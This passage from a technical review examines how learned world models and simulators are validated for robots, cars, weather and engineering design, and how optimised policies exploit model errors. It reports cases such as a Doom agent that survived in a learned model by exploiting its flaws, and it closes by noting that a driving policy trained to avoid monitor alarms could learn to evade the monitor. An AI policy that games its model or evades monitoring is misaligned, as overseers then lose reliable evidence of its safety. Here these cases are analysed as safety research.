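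These scenes resembled the training data of both the policies and the video model. For a harder test, the team edited images of the scenes to add unfamiliar toys, coloured backgrounds or new objects to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. The simulator correctly predicted that distracting toys would affect the best policy's success least and new objects most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, but the simulated rates were again too low.

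The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. In another, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The real robot did the same in both cases when the team staged the scenes with props. A simulator used to find hazards needs little validation, because a real trial can confirm each hazard found. To show that hazards are absent, the team would need to know how many real hazards the simulator misses, which the study did not measure.

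Other learned simulators overestimate how often a robot succeeds, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both simulators it tested on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, but the comparison had only five real rollouts per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes simulators that show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator. The overall bias was only 0.4 points because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled, but a safety case for one policy on one task would have to allow for the 7.1-point error.

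### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

Developers mostly want to know which policy is best, so they report how well a simulator preserves the policies' ranking. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a plan for building such simulators, uses correlation across policies as its central measure. A safety case needs the failure rate itself, which a simulator can get wrong even when the correlation is perfect. For example, if three policies fail in 11%, 12% and 13% of trials and a simulator predicts 1%, 2% and 3%, the correlation is 1, but the simulator has missed most of the failures.

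Correlation is a weak guide even to choosing a policy. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated the most that a team could lose by choosing the policy with the best simulated score for each task. Let K be the number of policies, T the number of tasks and r the correlation between simulated and real success rates. After the best rescaling, the simulator's squared errors can total at most KT(1 − r²)/4. To hide a gap g between the best policy and a worse one, it is enough to score both at their midpoint, which adds g²/2 to the squared error. If this happens on every task, then

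T g²/2 ≤ KT(1 − r²)/4, so g ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2).

With five policies, the correlation must be about 0.9995 to guarantee a loss of at most five points. None of the 51 correlations Viola collected from eleven robotics papers was high enough to guarantee this. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

Many of the same papers also report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, this metric takes the largest real performance gap with any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If the simulator has a single top choice on each task, the average loss per task from picking that policy is at most K/2 times the MMRV, where K is the number of policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies over 90 real sessions each and reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. The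 correlation alone would allow a loss of about 32 percentage points, but the MMRV limits it to 0.6, not counting sampling error in the real success rates. The world model also received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the test did not show whether the policy would have reacted normally to generated images.

A simulator with a perfect MMRV can still lead to the wrong choice when one policy has to do every task. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of real trials on one task and 30% on another, while policy B succeeds in 80% and 60%. A simulator that gives A 90% and 40%, and B 50% and 50%, ranks the policies correctly on both tasks. But A has the higher average in simulation, 65% to 50%, even though B's real average is 10 points higher.

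Viola's limits describe the worst possible simulator, and one with small random errors would do far better. But bad choices do occur in practice. In one set of published trials, policies chosen for each task using a conventional simulator called SIMPLER averaged 41.5 points below the best available. Using the best overall policy for every task would have reduced that gap to 25.5 points.

Real trials can correct a simulator's failure rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a smaller number of paired ones, in which the robot attempts the same task both in reality and in simulation. The simplest version is

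estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose the simulated failure rate is 4%, and comparing 200 pairs of real and simulated trials raises the estimate to 5%. The real trials alone would give a 95% margin of about ±3 points. If 2% of the pairs disagree, using the simulator narrows the margin to about ±2 points. If 10% disagree, the margin grows to ±4.4 points, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator. The method also can't establish that a failure happens once in ten million trials, because 200 pairs would almost certainly contain no such failure.

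### How and where policies fail

A simulator can reproduce a policy's success rate but misrepresent how the policy fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared how policies failed in seven world models with how they failed in a reference, mainly a conventional simulator. They ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times each. They also repeated the reference runs, which showed how much of any disagreement was due to chance, much as a stated measurement uncertainty would.

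| | World models | Repeated reference runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of where in the task policies fail | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 16 to 34 points | 6 points |

On one task, arranging blocks by size, a policy failed 66% of the time while grasping the small block. In one world model, that figure was 6% and most failures happened later, when the robot put a block down, so an engineer relying on the model would have tried to fix the wrong step.

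Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success. Turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95% of the world models' predictions understated the change.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence against the world models than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected pairs with a large change in the reference simulator. Even a world model whose errors had no consistent direction would usually understate such a change. They reran the reference with new random seeds to check that the changes were real, but they did not include pairs where the reference showed no change, so the test can't show whether the world models also predict failures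 that don't occur in the reference. The bottle result still matters for safety, because a developer might use such a model to decide which conditions a robot can handle.

### Learned driving simulators

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator that generates synchronised video for seven car cameras. Six versions of Xiaomi's driving software ranked in the same order in the simulator as in tests on real vehicles, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The minus signs presumably mean that a higher score on one measure goes with fewer problems on the other. With only six versions, the first correlation is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from −0.99 to −0.24 by the usual approximation.

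The Xiaomi model's generated videos include rocks falling onto a mountain road and a rear-end collision. The videos look plausible, but that doesn't show that they match a recorded rockfall or crash. In a separate test of how well the model could track an object's outline, the overlap with the true outline fell from 67% at the start to 55% after ten time steps and 17% after thirty.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests the narrower claim that a driving planner responds to simulated images as it does to real ones. For the same recorded moments, the planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop matched on 99% of frames. This is good evidence about the images, but the planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so disagreement on 1% of frames would mean about one changed decision per minute. The simulation also replays the recorded paths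 of other road users, so it cannot show how they would respond if the car behaved differently.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting validation to models like these through a ladder of requirements. The generated scenes must first look coherent, then respond to the car's actions. Next, the developer must declare the conditions and time span in which the responses are accurate, and detect cases outside them. The developer must then be able to tell the simulator's failures from the driving policy's. Finally, results in simulation must correlate with results in reality.

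They tried the lower rungs on two open driving models, using 400 short clips. A separate network estimated the car's path in each generated video.

| | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual distance from real footage (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Commanded manoeuvres carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with average error under 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

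Vista's video looks slightly more realistic, but Epona follows commands much better. A comparison of two models can't establish a general rule, but it shows that checking visual quality can't replace testing how a model responds to actions. Oefinger and colleagues checked their measuring instrument on real clips, where its average error was 0.77 metres, too small to explain the results. Both models were poor at starting and stopping. Braking from 100 km/h on a dry road takes about four seconds, and neither model stays within half a lane's width for long enough to be used to judge a full emergency stop.

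The top level of the ladder is not strict enough for a safety case, because it requires only a correlation, not an accurate failure rate. A developer could reach it with a simulator that misses most collisions, as long as it misses them at about the same rate for every version of the software.

### Good predictions without the physical law

A model would be easier to trust in new conditions if it had learned the underlying physics. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested for this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) by training video generators on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or followed a parabola. Because the researchers knew the equations of motion, they could measure the errors precisely. With more data and larger networks, errors fell for speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside that range, errors were around ten times as large and hardly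 improved.

The networks seemed to copy the most similar training example. After training only on slow and fast balls, they often turned a medium-speed ball into a slow or fast one. After training on red balls and blue squares, they turned a blue ball into a blue square. A test set drawn at random from the training conditions would not have revealed these errors.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas they found looked nothing like this law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

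The predicted orbits could still have been accurate. Accurate enough orbits contain roughly the right accelerations whatever the network has learned, because the central differences used earlier for the sagging string also turn closely spaced positions into accelerations. The experiment shows that the network did not readily reuse Newton's law for a related task. An engineer could still rely on the network for solar systems like those in the tests, but would have no reason to expect it to work for, say, a much heavier star. A program that integrates Newton's equations needs no new training for that case.

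### Storms outside the training record

Weather forecasting is a fairer test of practical value because forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. Wilke (2026) notes in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* that learned models such as GraphCast match conventional forecasts on ordinary measures of skill. But good average performance over many days is weak evidence that a model can predict the rare storms that do the most damage.

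Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that problem in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). They retrained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data with all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, then had it forecast category 5 storms. It predicted storms that were too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

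The researchers could isolate the cause because they controlled the model's training data. They tested only one early model, so newer designs may do better, but a study of real record-breaking weather found a similar weakness. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), by Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues, compared three learned models, including GraphCast, with a leading conventional one. The conventional model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to underestimate how extreme the events were, and their errors were larger when an event broke the old record by a wider margin.

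A developer can copy the cyclone test wherever the data allow it by withholding the most severe cases, retraining the model, and checking its predictions for those cases. For a driving model, these might be the hardest braking events. The result would show whether the model can extrapolate at all, though it would not measure the error for cases worse than any on record. A random split does not test extrapolation in this way because it puts severe cases in both the training and the test data.

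### Models that an AI writes

People can read the rules of a model written as a program, which should make mistakes easier to find. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested whether language models write the right rules. They gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal model of each game, listing the players, possible states, available actions, chances of each outcome and what each player can observe. They asked each language model three times per game, which produced 135 formal models.

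Of the 135 models, 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that probabilities added up to 1 and that actions led to valid states. Djaffal and colleagues then compared each model with a human-written reference, ignoring differences in names and following the game for up to three moves. Only 28 matched exactly. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that a model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's structure that the reference supports. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

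| Language model | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |

When modeling the games, the language models tended to add structure. One game had two possible bids, but Claude Opus 5 allowed four, even though the instructions ruled out inventing amounts. The resulting model had 101 states, and a planner using it would be solving a different game. When modeling open-ended situations, most of the language models instead left out expected structure. An automated checklist for the content of the games passed all 135 world models, so it would not have caught these errors either.

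The figure of 28 understates how many models were usable, because the comparison counts extra detail as an error, though two people can describe the same game at different levels of detail. The scores varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some descriptions allowed several reasonable readings. Djaffal and colleagues also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning and did not test whether the differences led to worse plans. Even so, passing the audit was poor evidence of a match.

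Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) argue for AI-written programs as world models in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. A network that gets one step in ten wrong stays exact for 20 steps in about 12% of its rollouts, whereas a program with the right rules makes no such errors. They had a language model write programs for three small worlds, including a queue of hospital patients, from plain-language rules. All 24 rollouts of 20 steps exactly matched hand-written reference programs, while none did when a language model predicted each step directly. The programs also correctly answered every test question about values ten times outside the usual range, while a network trained on 10,000 examples answered none correctly.

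These programs counted as "verified" if they ran without errors and respected a few stated constraints, such as that a queue's length can't be negative. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks does not show that the rules are right. When a small, weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none was correct in every branch. The lead author's company develops the software that the paper promotes.

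A difference in the tasks helps reconcile the two studies. In the successful experiment, people had already decided what the rules were and the AI only had to translate them, whereas the game study also required it to choose a suitable formal description. A program that includes an impossible bid will include it in every rollout, so exact execution does not protect against that kind of mistake. But a reviewer could find the extra bid by reading the list of actions and delete it, which can't be done with an error about physics spread across a video model's weights. Neither study compared a program with measurements of a real system, so neither validated one in the engineers' sense.

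### Defining the domain for images and text

For a wing section, an engineer can state the validation domain as a range of speeds and angles, so it is easy to tell whether a new case falls inside it. A driving model takes in millions of pixels, and a range for each would be useless. A child stepping off the kerb may change only a few hundred pixels, while two images of the same street can differ in almost every pixel.

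Oefinger and colleagues therefore define the domain by the training data, so a new input is inside it if it resembles what the model has seen. They want the simulator to detect and refuse other inputs, for instance by checking whether several separately trained models disagree. No general method does this reliably yet, and models trained on the same data can share a bias. The model may also be inaccurate under some conditions in its training data, so being inside this domain gives less assurance than being inside a validation domain.

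The domain has to cover actions as well as scenes. Recordings of human drivers contain thousands of ordinary approaches to a junction and very few in which the driver accelerates towards a pedestrian. A model trained on them may predict an ordinary approach well but have no basis for predicting what happens when the driver accelerates, even if both cases begin with the same image. Developers would need to get the missing cases from test tracks or trusted simulators.

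Text descriptions raise a similar problem. Djaffal and colleagues gave the language models descriptions of workplace and social situations with and without the name of a country. In one case, Llama produced a world model with 8 states when the description named India and 16 when it named the United States. Each version was sampled once, and even identical requests often gave different world models, so chance could explain part of the difference. A developer who had validated the world model from one description would still have to check the one from the other.

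A more workable approach is to describe the domain by measurable physical factors, such as speed, lighting, road friction and the angle of an object, and vary them one at a time. Wilke proposes auditing learned models this way against a conventional simulation that has its own record of verification and validation. The learned model's error then becomes a function of a few named quantities, as it is for the wing. The steps between test values have to be small, because turning a bottle by 20 degrees took a policy from always succeeding to always failing. The list of factors can also omit one that matters, such as glare on a wet road.

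The small number of tasks also limits such claims. Viola calculates that even if a simulator chose perfectly on every published task, it would take 120 randomly drawn tasks to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an average loss of at most five points on new ones. The robot studies with full published results covered at most 17 tasks, mostly picked by hand.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that the value of simulated evidence depends on how independent the simulator is from the system under test and how well the simulated conditions cover the intended use. Independence is harder to establish when one company builds both the simulator and the system. For example, if neither a robot policy nor its simulator has learned how glass breaks, the policy may grip a tumbler too hard and the simulator may show the tumbler intact. More simulated trials would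 repeat the error, and only a test with real glass would expose it.

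## What happens when a planner or policy is optimised against the model

Validation measures a model's error on cases chosen without knowing where the model is wrong. A planner that searches for the best predicted result tends to pick cases where the model overestimates the result. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 designs that are all equally good in reality, and the simulation's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%. A design picked at random will usually perform within 2% of its prediction. But the design with the best prediction, which is the one the engineer would build, will fall short of its prediction by about 3.2% on average.

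Real designs differ in quality, which weakens this effect. But an optimiser that adjusts a design step by step can also make the error itself larger, and engineers have known this for decades.

### Designs that exploit the mesh

In topology optimisation, a computer decides which cells of a region should contain material and which should stay empty. Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, considered a plate that generates heat evenly and has to conduct it to a cold part of its edge through a limited amount of material. The cost Φ is proportional to the plate's average temperature. If u is the exact temperature and u_h the finite-element result, then

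Φ = Φ_h + ‖u − u_h‖²,

where the last term is the squared mesh error, measured as an energy. The computed cost Φ_h is therefore never too high. An optimiser can reduce it by improving the design or by finding a design with a larger mesh error.

Ordinary optimisation produces checkerboards, in which conducting cells touch only at their corners. Simple finite elements greatly overestimate how well heat flows through those corners. The same elements also make checkerboards artificially stiff in load-bearing structures, according to *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022).

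| Design | Cost on the mesh used for the search | Cost on a mesh eight times finer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimisation (checkerboard) | 4.57 | 5.25 |
| Optimisation with an error penalty | 4.63 | 4.76 |

The checkerboard looks 1.3% better on the search mesh but is 10% worse on the fine one, and its cost was still rising. In a companion paper, *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017), four mesh refinements raised another checkerboard's cost from 0.076 to 0.100. The last three results give an observed order of convergence of only 0.25. Richardson extrapolation gives a limit near 0.12, but this estimate is rough because the order is so low. A mesh study on an ordinary starting design would not have revealed the problem, because the convergence rate depends on the design and is worst for corner contacts.

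The penalty in the table estimates the mesh error from jumps in the heat flow between neighbouring cells. If the penalty is large enough and the design has no corner contacts, the penalised cost is at least as high as the true cost, so the optimiser gains nothing from a larger error. Pimanov and Oseledets chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. They also found that a large enough penalty removed the corner contacts, but they could not explain this theoretically.

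Aircraft designers face the same problem. Coppeans, Fidkowski and Martins (2025), in *Monolithic p-Adaptive High-Order Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, warn that over-optimising on a coarse mesh leads to false optima that the optimiser later has to backtrack from. Nemec and Aftosmis (2013), in *Output Error Estimates and Mesh Refinement in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, compare the improvement at each design step with the estimated mesh error. When the improvement is smaller than the error, the mesh is too coarse to show whether the design is getting better. For a shape meant to produce a quieter sonic boom, they increased the mesh from about 130,000 cells to 650,000 as the design improved. This took about half as long as using the finest mesh throughout.

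They also found that optimisation can make an error estimate unreliable. Suppose the optimiser seeks a lift coefficient of 0.55 by minimising (lift − 0.55)². If the computed lift has an error ε, the usual first-order estimate of the error in this objective is 2(lift − 0.55)ε. As the optimiser approaches its target, this estimate falls towards zero even if ε has not changed. Nemec and Aftosmis solved this by estimating the error in the lift itself.

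Engineers commonly rebuild the final design on a new mesh that follows its edges, then simulate it again. In *Revisiting the origin to bridge a gap between topology and topography optimisation* (2021), this raised the computed pressure drops of two flow channels by about 16% but did not change which was better. In *Large scale three-dimensional manufacturing tolerant stress-constrained topology optimization* (2020), the stresses computed on the new meshes agreed with the original ones. Simulating the final design again can reveal a false claim about it, but cannot recover better designs that the search rejected because of mesh error.

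### How errors accumulate over many steps

A planner looks several steps ahead, so errors in single steps can add up. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that, in every state the system reaches, this distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one is at most e. Suppose also that the model and reality run side by side from the same starting state, under the same policy, with their chance events matched as closely as the two distributions allow.

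1. While both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e.
2. They are therefore still together after T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T.
3. The probability that they have separated is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T, which is at most Te.
4. An event can happen in one run but not the other only if they have separated, so its probability differs between model and reality by at most Te.

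This is the reasoning behind the (1 − ε)^n formula in the guaranteed safe AI proposal. To trust a predicted failure probability to within one in a million over 1,000 steps, an engineer needs a per-step error e of at most one in a billion, because the errors can add up to 1,000e.

Sampling cannot practically establish this. By the rule of three (the 3/N limit used earlier for the automated car), showing that errors occur in fewer than one step in a billion takes about three billion steps without an error. That is the easiest case, in which the model makes definite predictions and every error is obvious. If outcomes are random, a single observation cannot show whether the predicted probabilities were right. As in the car example, this much testing would make the model unnecessary, because three billion steps are three million complete runs, enough to establish the failure probability directly.

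The bound also holds if e is the average error over the states that the policy reaches in reality. This requires less of the model, but e then applies to only one policy. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) defines a model's risk by its average error in deployment, which can be much larger than its average error in training. For example, a model with an error of 0.5 in one training step out of 10,000 and no error in the rest has an average training error of 0.00005. Its average error in deployment is 0.5 if the policy spends all its time in the badly modelled states.

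For many physical systems the bound is far too pessimistic, because total variation ignores how large an error is. If a model predicts a car's position with certainty but is one millimetre off, the distance is 1, the largest possible value. An alternative is to measure the error in millimetres. Suppose each step adds an error of at most d, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most L. After T steps the error is at most

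d (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

If a steering controller corrects deviations so that L is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10d. If L is 1.1, the bound after 100 steps is about 138,000d. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives such bounds for policies trained on a learned model's predictions, and recommends representations that keep factors like L small. The total variation bound is also too pessimistic if most errors don't affect the failure, such as giving a passing car the wrong colour, or are reliably on the safe side.

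### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning use a version of the accumulation bound called the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let a discount factor γ reduce the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much. The expected reward at step t differs between model and reality by at most te. Adding up the discounted differences gives

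difference in a policy's total value ≤ γe / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps and the highest possible total is 100. An e of 0.0001 then limits the difference to about 1. A horizon ten times longer would raise the limit roughly a hundredfold.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether an imperfect model can still rank policies correctly. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in reality. If policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or, trivially, every policy has the same value. The proof compares the directions in which a small change to the policy raises its value in the model and in reality. If these directions differ, some change improves the policy in the model and makes it worse in reality.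 If they agree everywhere, the two rankings are the same.

The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and it still applies when the choice is restricted to nearly optimal policies. But it shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists, and the loss from choosing the worse policy may be negligible. The paper therefore also calculates that an effective horizon of up to about √(ε/e) steps is safe if a designer can tolerate a wrong preference of size ε. For ε = 1, the limit is about 100 steps when e is 0.0001 and 10 steps when e is 0.01.

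### Policies that succeed only in the model

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, using only a learned model of the game. In early attempts, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. An agent trained with the model's randomness turned down almost to zero survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where an agent that moved at random survived for 210. An agent trained with much more randomness averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, probably because it could no longer rely on a particular error in the model.

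Exploitation is not always this severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, across three training seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that this was because the planner used a short horizon and replanned after every step. One task is not much evidence, but the explanation fits the accumulation bound.

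The error is harder to notice when the developer also tests the policy in the same model. In the Stanford policy brief discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. Driving software that learns from such a model could pick up unsafe speeds for wet roads, and a test in the same model would not reveal the problem.

An example with invented numbers shows why ordinary validation could miss this. The distance a car needs to stop is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the friction coefficient on a wet road is 0.4 in reality but 0.6 in the model, and the car can see 40 metres ahead. The model correctly predicts whether the car can stop within that distance at every speed up to 64 km/h. The friction error is harmless in that range, and tests there, such as with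 a cautious driver at 54 km/h, would support the model. But training a policy to save time will push the car beyond that range to 78 km/h, the highest speed at which it can stop within 40 metres in the model. In reality it would need 60 metres, so it would hit an obstacle 40 metres away at about 45 km/h, which could kill someone.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to make the policy pessimistic about predictions that may be wrong. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes three such methods for policies trained on a fixed dataset. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, MOReL discourages the policy from entering uncertain regions, and COMBO estimates a policy's value more conservatively. If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's errors, a policy's penalised score is a lower limit on its real score. The mesh penalty in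 topology optimisation works the same way.

The uncertainty is hard to estimate. The mesh penalty is based on a theorem about finite elements, at least for designs without corner contacts. For learned models, developers often use the disagreement among separately trained models, called an ensemble. If all of them learned only from dry roads, they may agree in the rain, which makes the penalty small where it needs to be large. Pessimism also stops a policy from trying good actions that are rare in the data.

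Developers can also limit how far the policy relies on predictions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes WoVR, a robot-training method that starts simulated runs from selected frames so that errors have less time to build up. By the accumulation bound, the error is at most 5e after five steps and at most 1,000e after 1,000 steps. Shorter predictions help with training, but a safety claim about a 1,000-step journey still has to cover all 1,000 steps.

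New real-world data address the problem more directly, because they come from the states that the new policy reaches. *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, which keeps updating its world model with data from a physical robot running the latest policy. If the policy exploits an error in the model, the robot does worse than predicted, and those results go into the next round of training. With a car, though, collecting such data could cause crashes, so the early rounds need a test track or a driver ready to intervene.

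*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) presents a method for repairing a model without new real data. A person compares two simulated runs and chooses the more physically realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which run is more successful might choose one that reaches the goal by passing through a wall. The method concentrates on cases where an ensemble's predictions differ. In small mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 84% to 97%, and in larger ones from 88% to 95%.

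A program that knew the correct answers made these comparisons, so the results do not show how well people would do. Training a model from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 observed moves. The remaining 5% of errors could also matter a great deal. In a maze with 200 open cells and four possible moves from each, 5% is 40 wrong moves, and just one that passes through a wall blocking a shorter route is enough to mislead a planner.

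A separate evaluation model, built by other people from other data, serves the same purpose as the engineers' new mesh. It can reveal an exploited error unless it contains the same error. But it becomes less useful if developers keep changing the policy until the policy passes. Suppose the evaluation model wrongly approves 5% of unsafe policies. If a developer submits 50 unsafe policies and each result is independent, the probability that at least one passes is 92%. The developer has then optimised against the evaluation model too, even though no training algorithm used it. A safety case should therefore report how many versions failed before one passed.

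### Environments that change after deployment

People respond to the systems around them, unlike air, which behaves the same whether or not an engineer has simulated it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares this response with the Lucas critique in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a policy based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy.

Suppose recordings of human traffic show that a pedestrian steps in front of a passing car once in every 1,000 passes, and an automated car fails to stop in one of every 100,000 such cases. The expected collision rate is one per 100 million passes. Once pedestrians learn that the car nearly always stops, they may step out once in every 50 passes. The collision rate then rises twentyfold, to one per five million passes, although the car brakes as well as before and the model was accurate when its developers tested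 it. More recordings of human drivers would not reveal this change. The developers would have to study how people behave around the automated car itself, or allow for the worst plausible response.

Deployment can also take a system into new states even when nobody else changes their behaviour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot identifies a rarely used shortcut as the best route, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there.

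Suppose the robot made 10,000 training trips, only ten of them through the shortcut, and never met a forklift. With 95% confidence, the full record limits the rate of encounters to about three in 10,000 trips, but only while the robot keeps the same mix of routes. The ten shortcut trips alone are consistent with a rate of up to 26%, and this is the limit that applies if the new policy takes the shortcut every time. A mesh study would face a similar problem only if the engineer changed the shape of the wing after estimating the error.

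### Monitoring the model while it is in use

Because these changes happen after testing, developers need to check the model's assumptions during operation, with runtime monitors like those in the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Delgrange proposes using a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens and keep updating the estimate of the model's error. If the safety margin becomes too small, the system could reject a risky change to its policy, collect more data or mark a route as uncertified. This is a research agenda without experiments, but parts of it resemble the regular reviews that nuclear regulators require.

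In the skidding example, such a monitor could detect the error too late. The model may predict the car's position correctly while the car drives at a steady speed. The wrong friction value shows up only when the car brakes, and at 78 km/h the car cannot stop within 40 metres. A useful monitor would have to measure the road's grip earlier, perhaps from slight wheel slip, and slow the car to below 64 km/h before an obstacle appears.

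Suppose a safety case claims one collision per ten million hours, but the real rate is one per 100,000. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would go 100 days on average before its first collision. A monitor that counted only collisions would detect nothing until then, so it also needs to track more frequent events such as hard braking and near misses. But a change in the number of near misses is useful evidence only if their relation to collisions stays the same.

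Some errors involve things the system does not observe or represent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, dragging the person. A monitor that compared predicted and observed traffic around the car might have detected no error.

Making a monitor more sensitive causes more false alarms. If it checks ten predictions per second and wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will interrupt the car 3.6 times an hour. Developers will want to reduce these interruptions, but if they train the policy to avoid alarms, it may learn to evade the monitor without driving more safely. The optimiser would then be exploiting the monitor's errors as well as the model's.
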